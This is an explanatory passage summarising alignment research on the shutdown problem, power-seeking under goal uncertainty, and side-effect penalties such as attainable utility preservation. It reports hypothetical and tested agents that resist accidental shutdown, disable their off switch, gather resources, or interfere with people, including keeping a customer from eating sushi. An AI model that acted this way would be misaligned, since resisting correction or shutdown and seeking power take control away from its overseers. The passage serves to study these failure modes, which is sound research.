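According to Arbital, making the agent believe it cannot learn its goal by observation does not help. The agent defers because it thinks people's behavior reflects the right goal, and if so, it can learn the goal by watching them.

An agent that has finished learning its goal is in the same position as one that always knew it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about agents that have consistent preferences and care only about results. If such an agent can influence whether its shutdown button is pressed, it causes or prevents a press depending on which expected outcome it prefers. The paper questions whether this result alone supports predictions of catastrophe.

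### Gathering resources while waiting

An agent waiting to learn its goal may also prepare for it. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study an agent that will learn its true reward function from a person at a later date. If it earns an average reward of a at each of the n steps before then, its plan is worth, per step,

(1 − γⁿ) × a + γⁿ × POWER,

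where POWER is that of the state it has reached when it learns the goal. Unlike the agents in the power-seeking theorems, this one averages over possible goals itself, so it values options for the same reason an investor does.

Suppose the agent will learn its goal in ten steps. Until then, it can either do useful work, with an average reward of 0.6 and a POWER of 0.6 at the end, or gather resources, with an average reward of 0.3 and a POWER of 0.75 at the end. It should gather resources if the discount factor γ exceeds 0.96. If learning the goal takes fifty steps, γ must exceed 0.992, because the agent gives up useful work for longer. For a fully patient agent, the choice depends only on POWER.

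Such preparation can be harmless. Turner and colleagues compare it to a restaurant preparing for a range of possible orders, or an Uber driver waiting where many customers are likely to appear. But the agent in their model cannot influence when the person reveals the goal, so it gains nothing by interfering with that person. Turner and colleagues warn that in practice an agent that maximizes its POWER might stop people from correcting it or move beyond their reach.

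An agent that is uncertain about its goal may accept shutdown by someone who knows what that goal should be, but still resist an accidental shutdown, which would destroy its options and teach it nothing about that goal.

### Rewards for preserving options

Designers can also reward an agent directly for keeping options open. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) adds a reward for being able to carry out a randomly chosen task later. Breaking a vase reduces this reward, because some future tasks might need the vase. In one test, an agent had to move a box to reach its goal. With the added reward, the agent pushed the box to a spot where it could still be moved. An agent rewarded only for being able to return to its starting state pushed the box into a corner, since any push made a return impossible.

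The same reward can encourage an agent to interfere with people. In another test, an agent took a sushi dish off a conveyor belt before a customer could eat it, because some future tasks involved the dish. In a simplified version with two possible future tasks, let F₀ be the probability that the task needs the sushi uneaten and F₁ the probability that it needs the sushi eaten. Interfering increases the agent's reward if

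F₀ > (1 − γ)F₁.

An agent with γ above 0.95 interferes even if the second task is twenty times as likely. A patient agent loses little by saving the sushi, since it can still let the customer eat it later.

Krakovna and colleagues correct this by comparing the agent's position with a default, such as where it would be if it had done nothing. The agent gets no credit for keeping a task possible if that task would have become impossible by default. With this change, the agent left the sushi alone.

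*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced *attainable utility preservation*, a method that penalizes an agent for changing its ability to pursue a set of other goals, even randomly chosen ones. The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses. Otherwise, an agent about to be shut down could disable its off switch without penalty, since staying on only increases what it can do. In the paper's tests, an agent penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while one penalized for both left it alone and gave up its task.

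The agent must also look far enough ahead. If it compares disabling the switch now with doing nothing for one step and then disabling it, the difference looks small. In one example with a discount factor of γ = 0.996, that comparison gives a penalty of 1, while comparing disabling the switch with being shut down gives 250. With a low discount factor, the agent cares mostly about its immediate surroundings, so even ordinary movement brings a large penalty.

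Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli later tested the method on agents that learned their true goal after ten steps. For random goals, it did better than ordinary training 78 percent of the time in one environment and 49 percent in another. Designers must also choose the size of the penalty. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes adjusting it while the agent runs, to guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

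Both kinds of reward measure the agent's options, which can differ from other people's. Suppose a robot locks a door and keeps the only key. It can still reach every room almost as easily as before, so its own options barely change, but everyone else loses access. Turner says in his thesis that he has no method that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power.
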